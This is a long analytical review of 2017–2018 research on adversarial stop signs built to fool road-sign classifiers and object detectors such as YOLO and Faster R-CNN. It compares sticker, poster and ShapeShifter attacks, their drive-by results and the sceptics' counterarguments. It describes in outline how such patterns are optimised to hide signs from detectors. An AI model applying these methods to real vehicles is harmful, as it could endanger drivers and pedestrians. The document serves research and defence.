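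The number of correct frames also depended on how the driver approached the sign. At 20 mph a car covers 5 feet in 0.17 seconds. A camera running at 30 frames per second records about five frames in that time, so a sample of every tenth frame would include at most one of them. The car must have been moving at 2 to 4 mph for five sampled frames to fall so close to the sign. If it had kept up its speed, the same stickers would have fooled the classifier in at least 97% of the sampled frames (28 of 29). If the driver had instead waited 4 feet from the sign for another ten seconds, 30 more correct frames would have brought the rate down to 44%. In all three cases, the classifier first labels the sign "Stop" from about 5 feet away.

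At 20 mph, taking every tenth frame gives one picture every 3 metres, so the sampling could also have missed a short stretch of road, as in Lu and colleagues' road test. In this test, the classifier might have read the altered sign correctly in that stretch.

### Imperfect crops and votes over frames

A person cropped every frame in these tests, and a car's own crops would be less exact. The researchers later checked how much this matters by using pseudo-random crops, which a program places with some variation. In the two cases reported in the 2018 version of the paper, targeted success was 70% and 60%, and untargeted success was 90% and 100%.

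Both targeted figures are lower than any that the rectangular stickers achieved with hand-cropped images, so careful cropping did help the attacker. The untargeted figures are more relevant to whether a car stops, because a car that reads the stop sign as "Yield" or "Speed Limit 30" has failed to recognize it, just like one that reads "Speed Limit 45". By that standard, sloppy cropping protected the car very little. However, the check supplied the classifier with a region containing the sign, so it did not test whether a car's software would find the altered sign or crop it in the same wrong way in frame after frame.

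In the conference version, the researchers also expect a car to classify only some of its frames and perhaps choose a label by simple majority. Lu and colleagues had proposed such a vote as a protection, assuming that wrong labels would come in short runs among many correct ones. In the parking lot, however, most of the labels were wrong. A vote over the last five sampled frames would have delayed the correct answer, because it would have stayed at "Speed Limit 45" until at least three correct frames had arrived, by which time the car was beside the sign.

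With imperfect crops, the attacker's label would win less reliably. If each frame independently had a 60% chance of being classified as "Speed Limit 45", that label would have a majority in about 75% of votes over 11 frames. At 70% per frame, this would rise to about 92%. These figures are rough because real frames are not independent, as neighbouring views look alike. "Stop" would almost never win in either case, since at most one frame in ten was given the correct label.

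### How far the stickers answered Lu and colleagues

Evtimov and colleagues present their result as contradicting the July paper. They write that Lu and colleagues printed their signs on A4 paper, but Lu and colleagues cut the signs for their road test from 34-by-44-inch posters, eight of them from two sheets. They also write that Lu and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "not effective in the physical world", but that conclusion covered only existing methods. Elsewhere in the same paper, Evtimov and colleagues say more accurately that three existing algorithms had failed.

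The two results are compatible. Lu and colleagues drove towards prints smaller than a real stop sign, with patterns computed for a single view, and ran a detector on the whole scene. Evtimov and colleagues drove towards full-size signs with patterns designed for many views, some of them large and obvious, and gave a classifier only the sign. The two drives differed in too many ways to show which difference had made the stickers work. Lu and colleagues removed several of these differences that autumn by running Evtimov and colleagues' videos through a detector.

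Evtimov and colleagues did not study the driving software beyond the classifier, so no car in their test decided whether to brake. They acknowledged that a future car might look up signs in a database and rely less on reading them, though roadworks and outdated records would limit that protection. They also left open whether stickers designed for one classifier would mislead another whose workings the attacker didn't know. Every percentage in their table comes from the classifier that the stickers were designed against.

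### Why not just knock the sign over?

The most direct challenge to all of this work is that an attacker doesn't need it. Quartz suggested in July 2017 that a black marker and some poster board might work as well, and mentioned a Tesla that had read a highway junction sign as a speed limit of 105 mph with no attacker involved. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made the case in detail in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Their co-author Ian Goodfellow had disputed Lu and colleagues' reassuring conclusion in the summer of 2017.

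They mainly criticised the large body of work on defences, most of which assumed that an attacker may change an image only slightly. They could not find a real product or system where an attacker would need to make undetectable changes. They also compared attacks on a stop sign by effort and effectiveness. Making an adversarial sign takes expertise, and the sign may not fool a car whose software the attacker has never seen. Putting a bag over the sign, covering it with a picture of another sign or knocking it down takes no expertise. Knocking it down is also effective in any light and from any angle, which researchers had struggled to achieve with adversarial patterns.

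Gilmer and colleagues also argued that cars need to cope with such failures anyway. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack signs they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts printed with road signs. Even the best detectors miss some ordinary stop signs. A car that is safe only when it reads every sign correctly is therefore unsafe even without an attacker. On this view, making a model more resistant to small alterations could do more harm than good if it then recognised fewer ordinary signs.

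Evtimov and colleagues had come closest to answering this objection before it was made. They argued that people often see graffiti and stickers on signs and would take theirs for ordinary vandalism. A bagged or fallen sign is conspicuous, and somebody will probably report it, but a stickered one still works for human drivers and might stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues partly agree, writing that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. However, Evtimov and colleagues had not tested whether people would overlook their stickers, and left that to future user studies.

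The objection is convincing about what a typical vandal would do, but less so as a reason to ignore the drives, because a car's software can respond differently to a missing sign and a misread one. A car that finds no stop sign may still slow down because its map shows a junction. A car that reads "Speed Limit 45" may follow that false instruction and speed up despite the map. An attacker could get the same effect, though, by covering the stop sign with a real speed-limit sign.

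## The same drive-by videos shown to object detectors

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues ran Evtimov and colleagues' videos of altered stop signs through two detectors instead of a classifier. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Because the footage was the same, the difference from the classifier's results had to come from the software and how each frame was fed to it.

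### What the detectors found

Lu and colleagues used off-the-shelf versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, a public collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, including stop signs. They began with 20 still photographs from the sticker paper, which show four altered stop signs from five positions each. Evtimov and colleagues had reported that the classifiers gave the attacker's label in 17 of those photographs. Both detectors found the stop sign in all 20.

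This is the only result in the paper that readers can quantify. All the photographs were taken from 40 feet (12 metres) or closer, so only the videos can provide evidence about greater distances.

Lu and colleagues first ran the low-resolution videos from the sticker project's website. The detectors found the poster and the stickered signs about as well as the real sign. Both detectors did worse as the sign got smaller, and YOLO began to fail much earlier than Faster R-CNN. This is a weak test, because low resolution may remove some of the detail meant to mislead the detector. Lu and colleagues therefore obtained the full-resolution videos from Evtimov and colleagues. YOLO did better on these, and Faster R-CNN found even small, distant signs accurately.

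The paper gives no frame counts for any of the videos. Lu and colleagues write that the effects "are so strong that there is no point in significance testing". That is fair for the broad claim, because the stickers had misled the classifiers in about 85% of sampled frames, and a failure rate that high would be obvious in the detectors' output. A significance test would also mean little because frames from the same drive are not independent.

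Counts would have helped show how far away each detector first found the altered sign and the clean one. Suppose the stickers delayed the first detection by 5 metres. At 20 mph and 30 frames per second, that is about 17 frames in an approach of roughly 255, and a viewer could still reasonably describe the two signs as equally easy to detect. But if the delay moved the first detection from 17 metres to 12, a car travelling at 30 mph could no longer stop in time.

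### What close cropping removes

Most of the October paper argues that a classifier fed cropped pictures is a poor stand-in for a detector. In the sticker tests, a person found the sign, which is a detector's first step, and did so more accurately than a detector would.

Cropping closely and resizing the result evens out the sign's size and also removes most of the slant. A camera 37 degrees to one side of a sign, as in the last 4 metres of the earlier example, records the sign about 80% as wide as it is tall. Stretching the crop to a square makes the octagon nearly regular again. Lu and colleagues conclude that the tests could not show whether the stickers work across distances and angles, because the images given to the classifier varied so little in apparent distance and angle.

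They had to guess how the cropping worked because the version of the sticker paper they were answering did not describe it in detail. Their guess was good, as Evtimov and colleagues later explained that they had controlled each crop by hand to match the pictures used to design the pattern. The cropped pictures still showed some effect of slant, which is one reason Evtimov's group had enlarged the stickers.

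Lu and colleagues also argue, more abstractly, that if a classifier does well on ordinary test pictures, the pictures it gets wrong must occupy only a small part of the space of all likely pictures. A pattern that works over two viewing angles and a range of sizes needs a continuous set of misclassified pictures inside that small part. They question how a network could come to organise its errors this way, and think a simpler explanation is that cropping had removed the variation.

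I find this less puzzling than they do. The errors don't need to be neatly organised in general, because the attacker searches for the unusual pattern that produces wrong answers from nearly every view. Cropping probably made the sticker attack much easier, but a pattern can work across changes of view without it. Athalye's altered cat picture had already kept its false label through random zooms and rotations, with no cropping to undo them.

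### Small inputs

Lu and colleagues suggest that an attacker may need to change fewer pixels to confuse the classifier because its input is a close crop of 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 in total), nearly all of which show the sign. They contrast this with YOLO, in which each prediction draws on at least one cell of a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell has 64 by 64 pixels (4,096 in total).

These figures are for the first version of YOLO, but Lu and colleagues cite Redmon and Farhadi's *YOLO9000* (2016), which introduced the second version. *Three Paper Thursday*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, also names YOLO9000 as the detector they tested. The second version normally divides an image of 416 by 416 pixels into a 13 by 13 grid, so each cell is 32 pixels wide, the same width as the classifier's input. This removes the fourfold difference, although the detector's predictions also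 draw on pixels beyond the cell.

The larger problem is that most of the pixels in a cell may not show the sign. With the camera from the earlier examples and an input 448 pixels wide, the sign fills a 64-pixel cell only when the car is about 4 metres away. At 15 metres the sign is about 16 pixels wide, so it has about a quarter of the pixels it has in the classifier's crop. That leaves less room for the attacker's pattern but also less evidence of a stop sign for the detector to use. It isn't clear which effect matters more, so this is the weakest of the paper's arguments.

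### Boxes that land off the sign

The argument about box position is stronger, and intersection over union, the measure of fit between a drawn box and the true one, helps to show why. Suppose a sign 15 metres away is 70 pixels wide and 70 tall in the frame. The detector draws a box of the right size, but 10 pixels too far to the right and 10 pixels too low. The calculation is:

- shared area: 60 × 60 = 3,600 pixels
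- total area covered: 4,900 + 4,900 − 3,600 = 6,200 pixels
- intersection over union: 3,600 / 6,200 = 0.58

An evaluation that requires a score of 0.5 would accept this box. If the detector resized the box's contents to 32 by 32 pixels, as in the sticker tests, the sign would sit about 4.6 pixels from its expected position both horizontally and vertically. A sticker 10 centimetres wide is only 4.3 pixels wide at that scale, so it would be displaced by more than its own width. A centred box that is 40% too wide and 40% too tall still scores 0.51, but the sign inside it shrinks from 32 pixels across to 23.

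Detectors at the time normally drew loose boxes. Redmon and Farhadi report that YOLOv2's average precision on COCO was 44.0 when a box needed an overlap of 0.5, and 19.2 when it needed 0.75. The score for a version of Faster R-CNN fell from 45.3 to 23.5. Lu and colleagues doubt that better engineering would easily fix this, because a detector looking for very accurate boxes has to search through more of them, which creates more opportunities for false detections.

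Their argument fits Faster R-CNN best, because that detector does label the contents of separate boxes. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes how it places nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at each of about 2,400 positions in the image. The detector adjusts these boxes, scores how likely each is to contain an object, and can pass as few as 300 on for labelling. Several of these may overlap the same sign. To hide the sign, a pattern has to work in all of them, because one box with a high enough stop-sign score is a detection.

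YOLO doesn't cut out boxes before labelling them, so the difficulty in attacking it is where the sign falls on its grid. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) point out in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* that a sign moves from one grid cell to another as the car moves, and that a pattern has to work in all of those cells. Their configuration of YOLO predicted five boxes in each of 361 cells, or 1,805 boxes per frame.

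Box shift probably doesn't fully explain why the detectors found the stickered signs. When the sticker researchers later tried imperfect crops, their classifiers still gave a wrong label at least 90% of the time. Their crops may have been tighter than a detector's boxes, but the result suggests that a badly placed box doesn't usually restore the correct label.

### What surrounds the sign

A close crop also leaves out the post, the road and the junction, which a detector can use. Lu and colleagues note that YOLO predicts from much of the image and doesn't distinguish pixels inside a box from those outside it. According to Ren and colleagues, the network that proposes boxes in Faster R-CNN uses an area 171 or 228 pixels across at each position, depending on the version, which is two or three times the width of the sign in the example above.

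Lu and colleagues leave open how much this information helps. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, report that they had to simulate a wider range of physical conditions to mislead a detector than to mislead a classifier, and they think context is probably the reason. Neither group separated the effect of context from the other differences between detectors and classifiers. One way to do so is to put the same altered sign in front of a blank background and see whether the detector still finds it.

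### Why a failed transfer doesn't show immunity

The stickers and the poster were designed against two small road-sign classifiers. When Lu and colleagues replaced these with detectors, they changed the network, its training pictures, its list of labels and the cropping all at once. The rerun shows that the patterns did not transfer to the two detectors tested, but not which change was responsible or whether a pattern designed against a detector would work.

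The labels alone could account for much of the result. The attackers had searched for patterns that a classifier would label "Speed Limit 45" or "Speed Limit 80", but COCO has no label for speed-limit signs, so neither detector could have produced the intended output. LISA-CNN also had to distinguish 17 kinds of road sign, so covering part of the lettering might be enough to make it output a different sign. A COCO detector has to distinguish a stop sign from cars, people, kites and background, and a red octagon may be enough for that even with stickers on it.

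Lu and colleagues could have run a simple control by giving the hand-cropped frames to another road-sign classifier that the attackers had not used. If that classifier had labeled the frames as stop signs, the change of model would have been enough to explain the rerun's result, without any special property of detectors. If it had misclassified them too, the case for a real difference between classifiers and detectors would have been much stronger.

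Patterns can also fail to transfer from one detector to another. That December, three of the four authors published patterns designed against Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). When they digitally added one of these patterns to a stop sign in test frames with sky behind it, Faster R-CNN found the sign in none of 15 frames, while YOLO found it in 14. With trees behind the sign, Faster R-CNN again found it in no frames and YOLO in 7 of 10. The failure of stickers designed against a small classifier is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would resist a pattern designed against it.

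Lu and colleagues allow for this in the October paper's conclusion, writing that they "do not claim that detectors are necessarily immune", only that no evidence yet existed that anyone could make a physical object that fools one. They make the same reservation with the word "currently" in the title. But they speculate that a pattern effective across sizes, angles, lighting and box positions might not exist. They think it more likely that someone could make a pattern that fools a detector only occasionally, which they consider much less of a nuisance. Occasional failures are less of a nuisance only if they don't cluster just before the braking point.

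### Where the two groups stood

The sticker researchers had never claimed to fool a detector. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this in their December paper, noting that the sticker paper doesn't use the word. The exchange was friendlier than the titles suggest. The sticker researchers shared their videos and commented on the October manuscript, and Lu and colleagues thank all eight of them for improving it.

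They still had reason to think attacks on classifiers matter. The COCO detectors can't distinguish a 30 mph limit from a 45 mph limit, so a car needs other software to read speed limits. Sitawarin and colleagues' test system, for instance, searched for round shapes and then gave each one to a classifier. In a car built that way, finding the stickered sign would help little if the classifier then read it as a speed limit.

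By the end of 2017, both groups accepted that patterns made for a classifier were not enough to fool a standard detector. Eykholt and colleagues wrote in their December note that detectors were harder to fool with the same examples. They added in 2018 that the changes of view they had simulated for classifiers did not cover how much a sign's size and position vary within a whole scene. By then, both groups had begun to design patterns against detectors directly, with some success. It was still unclear whether such a pattern could hide a sign from a moving car, and for how much of the approach.

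## The first altered stop signs that detectors missed on video

In December 2017 and during 2018, three groups published stop signs designed to mislead detectors. Two of the groups had taken opposite sides in the 2017 dispute. Lu and colleagues had written in October that a detector's inexact boxes would probably make adversarial patterns hard to construct, but by December three of those four researchers had built a sign that Faster R-CNN often missed. The researchers behind the sticker tests followed with stickers designed to mislead YOLO. Chen and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Intel, then drove a car towards three printed signs, and Faster R-CNN recognised them as stop signs in one frame out of 1,217.

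### The sceptics build a sign

Lu and colleagues began with 22 videos of a camera approaching ordinary stop signs. They took five frames from each video and marked the sign's eight corners by hand, so that a program could paste a trial pattern onto every sign at the right size and slant. The program found the detection box with the highest stop-sign score in each frame. It then changed the pattern in tiny steps, hundreds or thousands of times, to lower the average of those scores. They used twelve videos to design the patterns, five to decide when to stop changing them and five for testing.

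A tiny change was enough to mislead Faster R-CNN in a single photograph, but a pattern that worked across the videos had to alter the sign heavily, even when the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original. For the first two of their three patterns, they stopped the search once the pattern fooled the detector in 90% of the frames they had set aside for checking. They let the third search run much longer, and it produced a far more extreme pattern. All three worked when pasted digitally into video frames, and Faster R-CNN found the stop sign in only 12 of 260 frames.

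The researchers then printed the patterns, stuck them to a real 30-inch stop sign and filmed the sign while driving past. A clean sign nearby served as the control.

| Printed pattern | Altered sign detected | Clean sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 121 of 185 frames (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the third pattern clearly made the sign harder to detect. The comparison may understate the patterns' effect a little, because the clean sign was only 20 inches across and looked as small as a full-size sign would from one and a half times the distance. Faster R-CNN would probably have detected a full-size clean sign more often.

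The background matters more. When the third sign stood in front of trees, Faster R-CNN found it in 13 of 77 frames and the clean sign in 71 of 77. Against the sky, the difference was much smaller: it found the altered sign in 65 of 132 frames and the clean one in 80 of 128. Chen and colleagues later objected that the altered sign contrasted so poorly with its background that even a person would struggle to see it, a possibility Lu and colleagues had already raised. The clean red sign stood out against the trees, but a heavily repainted one might blend into leaves whatever its pattern. Testing a sign with a random pattern in similar colours would have shown how much of the effect was camouflage.

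Camouflage explains one comparison from the sky drives less easily. The researchers printed the third pattern in a darker and a brighter version. Against the sky, where contrast was high, Faster R-CNN found the darker version in 43 of 67 frames and the clean sign in 60 of 67, so the pattern probably had a modest effect of its own. Very little can be learned from the brighter version's drive, because the detector found the clean sign in only about a third of the frames.

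The sign was also hardest to hide at close range. Faster R-CNN found the third sign in 48 of the 51 close-range frames that showed it against the sky. Lu and colleagues ran a statistical analysis of all their results and concluded that it is hard to make a detector miss a nearby stop sign. They give the distances only as "far", "medium" and "near", and they don't report the car's speed, so it's unclear whether those detections came early enough for the car to stop at the sign.

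They also tested whether the patterns depended on fine detail by shrinking each frame to half its resolution and enlarging it again. After this, the tiny changes made to single photographs no longer worked, and the detector found the sign in all ten cases. The resizing made almost no difference to the third printed sign, which the detector found in 72 frames instead of 78. Distance also removes fine detail, which helps explain why a pattern that has to work throughout an approach tends to be large and conspicuous.

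Smaller alterations mostly failed. When Lu and colleagues changed only one region of the sign, as an attacker using stickers would have to, the pattern sometimes hid distant signs on screen but not signs at medium or close range. The other group published the opposite result that same month.

### Stickers filmed from 30 feet

Eykholt and colleagues published a short note in December 2017 with several photographs and a video of a real stop sign with two coloured stickers on it. YOLO v2 detected the sign only when the camera was close. The note did not include frame counts. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) put the detection distance at about 3 to 4 feet in a blog post at the end of the month, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*. They also wrote that a real autonomous vehicle "would not see the STOP", although they had not tested one. Chen and colleagues complained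 that the note did not reveal the method and that the video showed only a short indoor approach.

The full paper appeared in 2018 at WOOT, a security workshop. Eykholt and colleagues adapted the method behind their earlier stickers to lower the highest stop-sign score in any of YOLO's boxes. Their first patterns failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the image, so they had the program place and rotate the sign at random in each round of the search. The early patterns also had pixel-sized detail and lost their effect at a distance. Penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels produced smoother patterns that worked from farther away.

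The researchers either covered the whole stop sign with a poster or put one rectangular sticker at its top and another at its bottom. They began filming 30 feet (9 metres) away and stopped when no part of the sign was in view. The table gives the frames in which each detector missed the stop sign.

| Altered sign | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
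| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The researchers had designed the patterns against YOLO, so the Faster R-CNN column measures how well they transfer to another detector. Transfer was weak outdoors, where Faster R-CNN missed the stickered sign in only 18.9% of frames. Even that figure may overstate the stickers' effect, because the Faster R-CNN software had a default confidence threshold of 0.8, so a stop-sign box scoring 0.7 would count as a miss. For YOLO the researchers used a threshold of 0.1, which makes hiding a sign much harder. The two columns also have different frame totals, although the paper describes them as the same videos and does not explain the difference.

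The paper reports no control test with a clean sign. This matters less for YOLO, because the same version detected a clean sign in every frame within 10 metres in a later test by Wang, Luo and colleagues. For Faster R-CNN at a threshold of 0.8, it is unknown how many of the 47 misses would have happened without stickers.

The camera was almost certainly not in a car. If it recorded 30 frames per second, the YOLO frame totals correspond to videos of 7 or 8 seconds, which is walking pace over 30 feet. A car at 30 mph would cover that distance in 0.7 seconds and record about 20 frames. It would also need about 45 feet to stop, so it would already be too close to stop in time when the video began. The results are relevant to slower cars, which can stop within 30 feet under hard braking from speeds up to about 24 mph. Eykholt and colleagues list moving vehicles as a question for future work.

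Faster cars need to detect a stop sign from more than 30 feet away, where the paper's observations suggest the attack is less likely to work. The researchers noticed that poor light, sharp angles and long distances could leave only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering visible. The pattern then lost its detail and the attack failed. They suggest that an attacker might do better in such conditions by attaching pieces to the edge of the sign to change its outline.

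### Where the stickers stopped working

YOLO often detected the stickered sign as it was leaving the frame. At the end of an approach, the camera is so close that part of the sign is out of view. A sticker can be out of view too, leaving only an ordinary piece of stop sign in the frame. Eykholt and colleagues did not see this with the poster, probably because some of its pattern is visible whenever any of the sign is.

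As in the earlier parking-lot test, these late detections can lower the attack's per-frame success rate without helping a car stop. If the camera moved at a steady pace and all the detections came at the end, YOLO found the stickered sign only in the last 4 or 5 feet indoors (37 of 247 frames) and the last 11 feet outdoors (84 of 230 frames). The indoor distance is close to the 3 to 4 feet in the blog post. A car travelling at 10 mph needs about 5 feet to stop, so it would have stopped in time outdoors but probably not indoors.

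The order of the frames could change that answer. If some of the 84 outdoor detections came at 25 feet, a car at 20 mph might have had enough warning too. Eykholt and colleagues do not report where each detection occurred. They argue that a real system would usually act on a majority of its predictions, and that their signs fooled YOLO in a majority of frames. By the same standard, both outdoor signs failed against Faster R-CNN. A moving car also can't use a majority over the whole video, because it has to decide before the video ends.

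The researchers also tried the reverse attack, with stickers meant to make YOLO report stop signs that were not there. The stickers were placed on a wall and a cupboard and filmed from within 10 feet, and they caused false stop sign detections in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. This attack was more sensitive to camera movement than the hiding attack, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

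### ShapeShifter and the parking-lot drives

Chen and colleagues called their method ShapeShifter. At each step, the program ran the detector to get its proposed boxes, held those boxes fixed, and changed the pattern to push all their labels away from "stop sign". It did this across random sizes, rotations and backgrounds, using the expectation-over-transformation method that Athalye had applied to classifiers.

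Chen and colleagues let the program change only the red part of the sign. Patterns strong enough to survive printing had made the sign hard for people to recognise, and leaving the white lettering intact solved this. They write that a person would probably notice the alterations but would still know that it was a stop sign.

They designed one sign to make the detector label it "person", one to make it label it "sports ball", and one to produce any wrong label or none, each in a strong and a weak version. They first photographed all six indoors from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. The strong versions kept "stop sign" from being the top label in 14, 14 and 11 of the 15 photographs. The weak versions, which looked more like a normal sign, did so in 2, 8 and 8. They used only the strong versions in the road test.

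For that test, the researchers put each sign beside a purchased stop sign in a parking lot. They drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 metres) at 5 to 15 mph, filming in 4K at 24 frames per second. They then ran every frame through Faster R-CNN and ignored any detection with a confidence below 30%. The published version, Chen and colleagues' 2018 conference paper, reports these counts:

| Sign | Frames | Labels given to the altered sign |
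|---|---|---|
| Designed for "person" | 405 | "Person" in 190, "stop sign" in 1, nothing in 214 |
| Designed for "sports ball" | 445 | "Sports ball" in 160, both "apple" and "sports ball" in 1, nothing in 284 |
| No chosen label | 367 | "Bird" in 6, nothing in 361 |

The detector found the purchased sign in every frame of all three videos. This result is much clearer than that of the December drives, in which Faster R-CNN missed about a quarter of the unaltered signs filmed alongside the third pattern. Both signs appeared in every frame, so neither the weather nor the detector's difficulty with small signs can explain why it missed the altered one.

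The purchased sign was an imperfect control because it differed from the altered print in material as well as pattern. In July 2017, Lu and colleagues had found that YOLO detected even clean prints later than real signs. A clean print on a third post would have isolated the effect of the pattern. It probably would not have changed the conclusion, though, because YOLO did eventually detect the clean prints, whereas Faster R-CNN missed ShapeShifter's signs for almost the whole approach.

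### Why the targeted scores are so much lower

The detector did not recognize the "person" sign as a stop sign in 404 of 405 frames (99.8%), and it labeled the sign a person in 47% of frames. It did not recognize the "sports ball" sign as a stop sign in 100% of frames, and labeled it a sports ball in 36%.

The gap comes from how a detector turns scores into labels. For each box, Faster R-CNN divides its confidence among background and the 80 kinds of object it can detect. A pattern hides the sign if it pushes the stop-sign score below 0.3, but a targeted attack must also raise the score of one particular label to at least 0.3. Suppose a box scores 0.10 for "stop sign", 0.25 for "person", 0.20 for "clock" and 0.45 for background. The detector reports nothing because no object reaches 0.3. This was the most common outcome in all three videos.

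The sign's size in the image also affects the label. The "sports ball" label appeared as the car came closer, when the sign was large enough for the detector to pick out something ball-like in the pattern. While choosing their targets, Chen and colleagues noticed that Faster R-CNN could recognise some objects, such as kites, when they were small in the image, but not others, such as trucks. An attacker who wants one wrong label throughout an approach therefore has to find an object that the detector recognises at every size, which isn't necessary for hiding the sign.

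The targeted results are also less stable. A preprint of the paper by Chen and colleagues gives 143 "person" frames out of 380 (38%) and 47 "sports ball" frames out of 421 (11%). The conference version gives 47% and 36%. In both versions, the detector labelled an altered sign "stop sign" only once in all three videos. Both describe the detections of the attacker's label as having medium confidence, which can be close to the threshold, where a small difference is enough to add or remove a detection.

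The higher score is usually the relevant one for a car that has to stop. The car might drive more cautiously if its detector reports a person at the roadside, but a detector that reports nothing gives it no reason to slow down. The sign with no chosen label, for which the detector reported nothing except "bird" in six frames, may therefore have been the most dangerous of the three.

A per-frame miss rate nearly determines the result of a whole approach only when it is near 0% or 100%. At 99.8% or 100%, software that requires two detections before accepting a sign would not have accepted any of these signs at any point in the approach, whatever the order of the frames. At Eykholt and colleagues' outdoor rate of 63.5%, the outcome could vary widely depending on which frames were missed.

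### How far the drives can be generalised

Each count comes from a single drive, and the indoor photographs suggest that another drive could have gone differently. In those photographs, Faster R-CNN recognised the sign with no chosen label as a stop sign from 25 feet, with a confidence of 0.91, and from 40 feet, with a confidence of 0.30. From 10 to 20 feet it labelled the same sign "clock" with near certainty. In the parking lot, the car passed through all these distances and the detector reported neither a stop sign nor a clock. The camera, the light and the surroundings had all changed, and on this drive the changes happened to favour the attacker.

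All three patterns failed at steep angles. From 5 feet away and 60 degrees to the side, Faster R-CNN recognised each of them as a stop sign, with confidences from 0.70 to 0.93. Chen and colleagues explain that they had not simulated slanted views. This weakness is of little use to a driver, because the viewing angle reaches 60 degrees only when the car is 1.7 metres short of the sign, if the sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path.

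A more serious limit is that the signs worked mainly on the detector Chen and colleagues had designed them to fool. They ran the indoor photographs of the strong signs through other detectors trained on the same dataset, and counted an attack as failing to transfer if the detector found a stop sign with a confidence of at least 0.3. Together, the seven detectors listed in the paper found a stop sign in 102 of 105 attempts for the sign with no chosen label, 75 of 105 for the "sports ball" sign and 60 of 105 for the "person" sign.

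Those totals combine very different results. One version of Faster R-CNN with a different internal network, ResNet-101, found the "person" sign in all 15 photographs. Another version, whose internal network was more closely related to the original, found it in only one. The outcome therefore depended on which trained network was inside, so "fools Faster R-CNN" is too broad a description. The sign that was missed most often in the parking lot also transferred worst. Chen and colleagues did not report running the parking-lot videos through the other detectors, so their transfer results don't show how those detectors would perform over a car's whole approach to a sign.

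The transfer test also shows how a scoring rule can hide stop-sign detections. In the main indoor results, the "person" sign failed in one photograph, the only one where "stop sign" was the top label. Under the transfer test's stricter rule, the original detector found a stop sign in three photographs. In the other two, it must have reported a stop sign along with a more confident "person". A car that responds to any stop-sign box could have responded to the sign in those two photographs as well.

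A car may run more than one model on the same image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* describes a vehicle test in which a printed ShapeShifter sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign at both distances. Software in the vehicle detected the disagreement and logged an alert, although in this test it did not send the alert to the driving system.

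### What was left of the 2017 dispute

ShapeShifter showed that an attacker with full access to a detector could make a pattern that fools it from most distances and angles, which Lu and colleagues had doubted. In drives that began about 61 metres away, the detector missed the altered signs in all but one frame. The majority vote over frames that Lu and colleagues had proposed would also have missed them, because the detector was correct in only one frame.

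Part of their scepticism held up, because all three groups needed large, visible changes. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that a detector's search for boxes acts as a natural defence. The weak version of ShapeShifter's "person" sign, which went undetected in 2 of 15 photographs, fits that view but doesn't establish the cause. A pattern also has to survive printing, distance and changes of light, which would require a strong pattern even if the detector's boxes were perfect.

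No one had shown that a car would run an altered stop sign. In Georgia Tech's *Erasing Stop Signs* (2018), Chen is quoted as saying that ShapeShifter had succeeded in attacking self-driving cars that use Faster R-CNN, but the researchers had analysed video from a phone mounted on a windshield while a person drove. In their paper, they acknowledge that most real systems probably do not use an off-the-shelf detector that looks for objects such as sports balls, and they write that it "remains to be shown" whether the attack works on systems where safety depends on detection.

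A year later, the same four researchers still treated this as an open question. In *Talk Proposal*, Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019) used a driving simulator to investigate whether such attacks threaten real systems. They had also made a T-shirt that caused the detector to label its wearer a bird. When they copied the shirt's pattern onto a simulated pedestrian, it worked only from a limited set of camera positions. A pattern designed inside the simulator worked from farther away. They also found that a detector given only depth information could still recognise a stop sign by its shape. Since a printed pattern does not change that shape, an attacker would also have to alter the sign's outline.

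Later simulations with a tracker further supported the sceptics. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on automated driving, tested reproductions of two altered signs. The ShapeShifter sign made the simulated car cross the stop line at 10 mph but not at 15 to 30 mph, and Eykholt and colleagues' sign never made it cross. Both prevented detection well at close range, but the car had already detected them from farther away and its tracker kept them in memory. Chen and colleagues' signs had prevented such early detection in the parking lot, where the car never exceeded 15 mph.

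## Later tests from moving cars and the effect of speed

A car at normal road speed records fewer frames of a sign than a car crossing a parking lot. Its camera also shakes harder and blurs each frame more, and the car needs more distance to stop. Since 2018 several groups have driven towards altered objects, mostly at one low speed. A few compared two or more speeds and found mostly small changes, not all in the same direction.

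### What speed does to the video

As it moves from 45 to 15 metres from a sign, a camera recording 24 frames per second takes 54 frames at 30 mph and about 430 at 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace. At any steady speed the frames are evenly spaced along the road, so the per-frame success rate should be the same at both speeds as long as the individual images look the same. With fewer frames, though, the rate varies more by chance.

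Blur does change the images. A camera gathers light for a short time, the exposure, and *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes motion blur as the sum of everything the object does in that time. For a roadside sign the amount follows from the pinhole model. A sign that stands D metres ahead of the camera and X metres to the side of its path appears fX/D pixels from the point the car is heading towards. As the car approaches at speed v, the sign slides outwards in the image at fXv/D² pixels per second. During an exposure of t seconds it therefore smears over

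b = fXvt / D²

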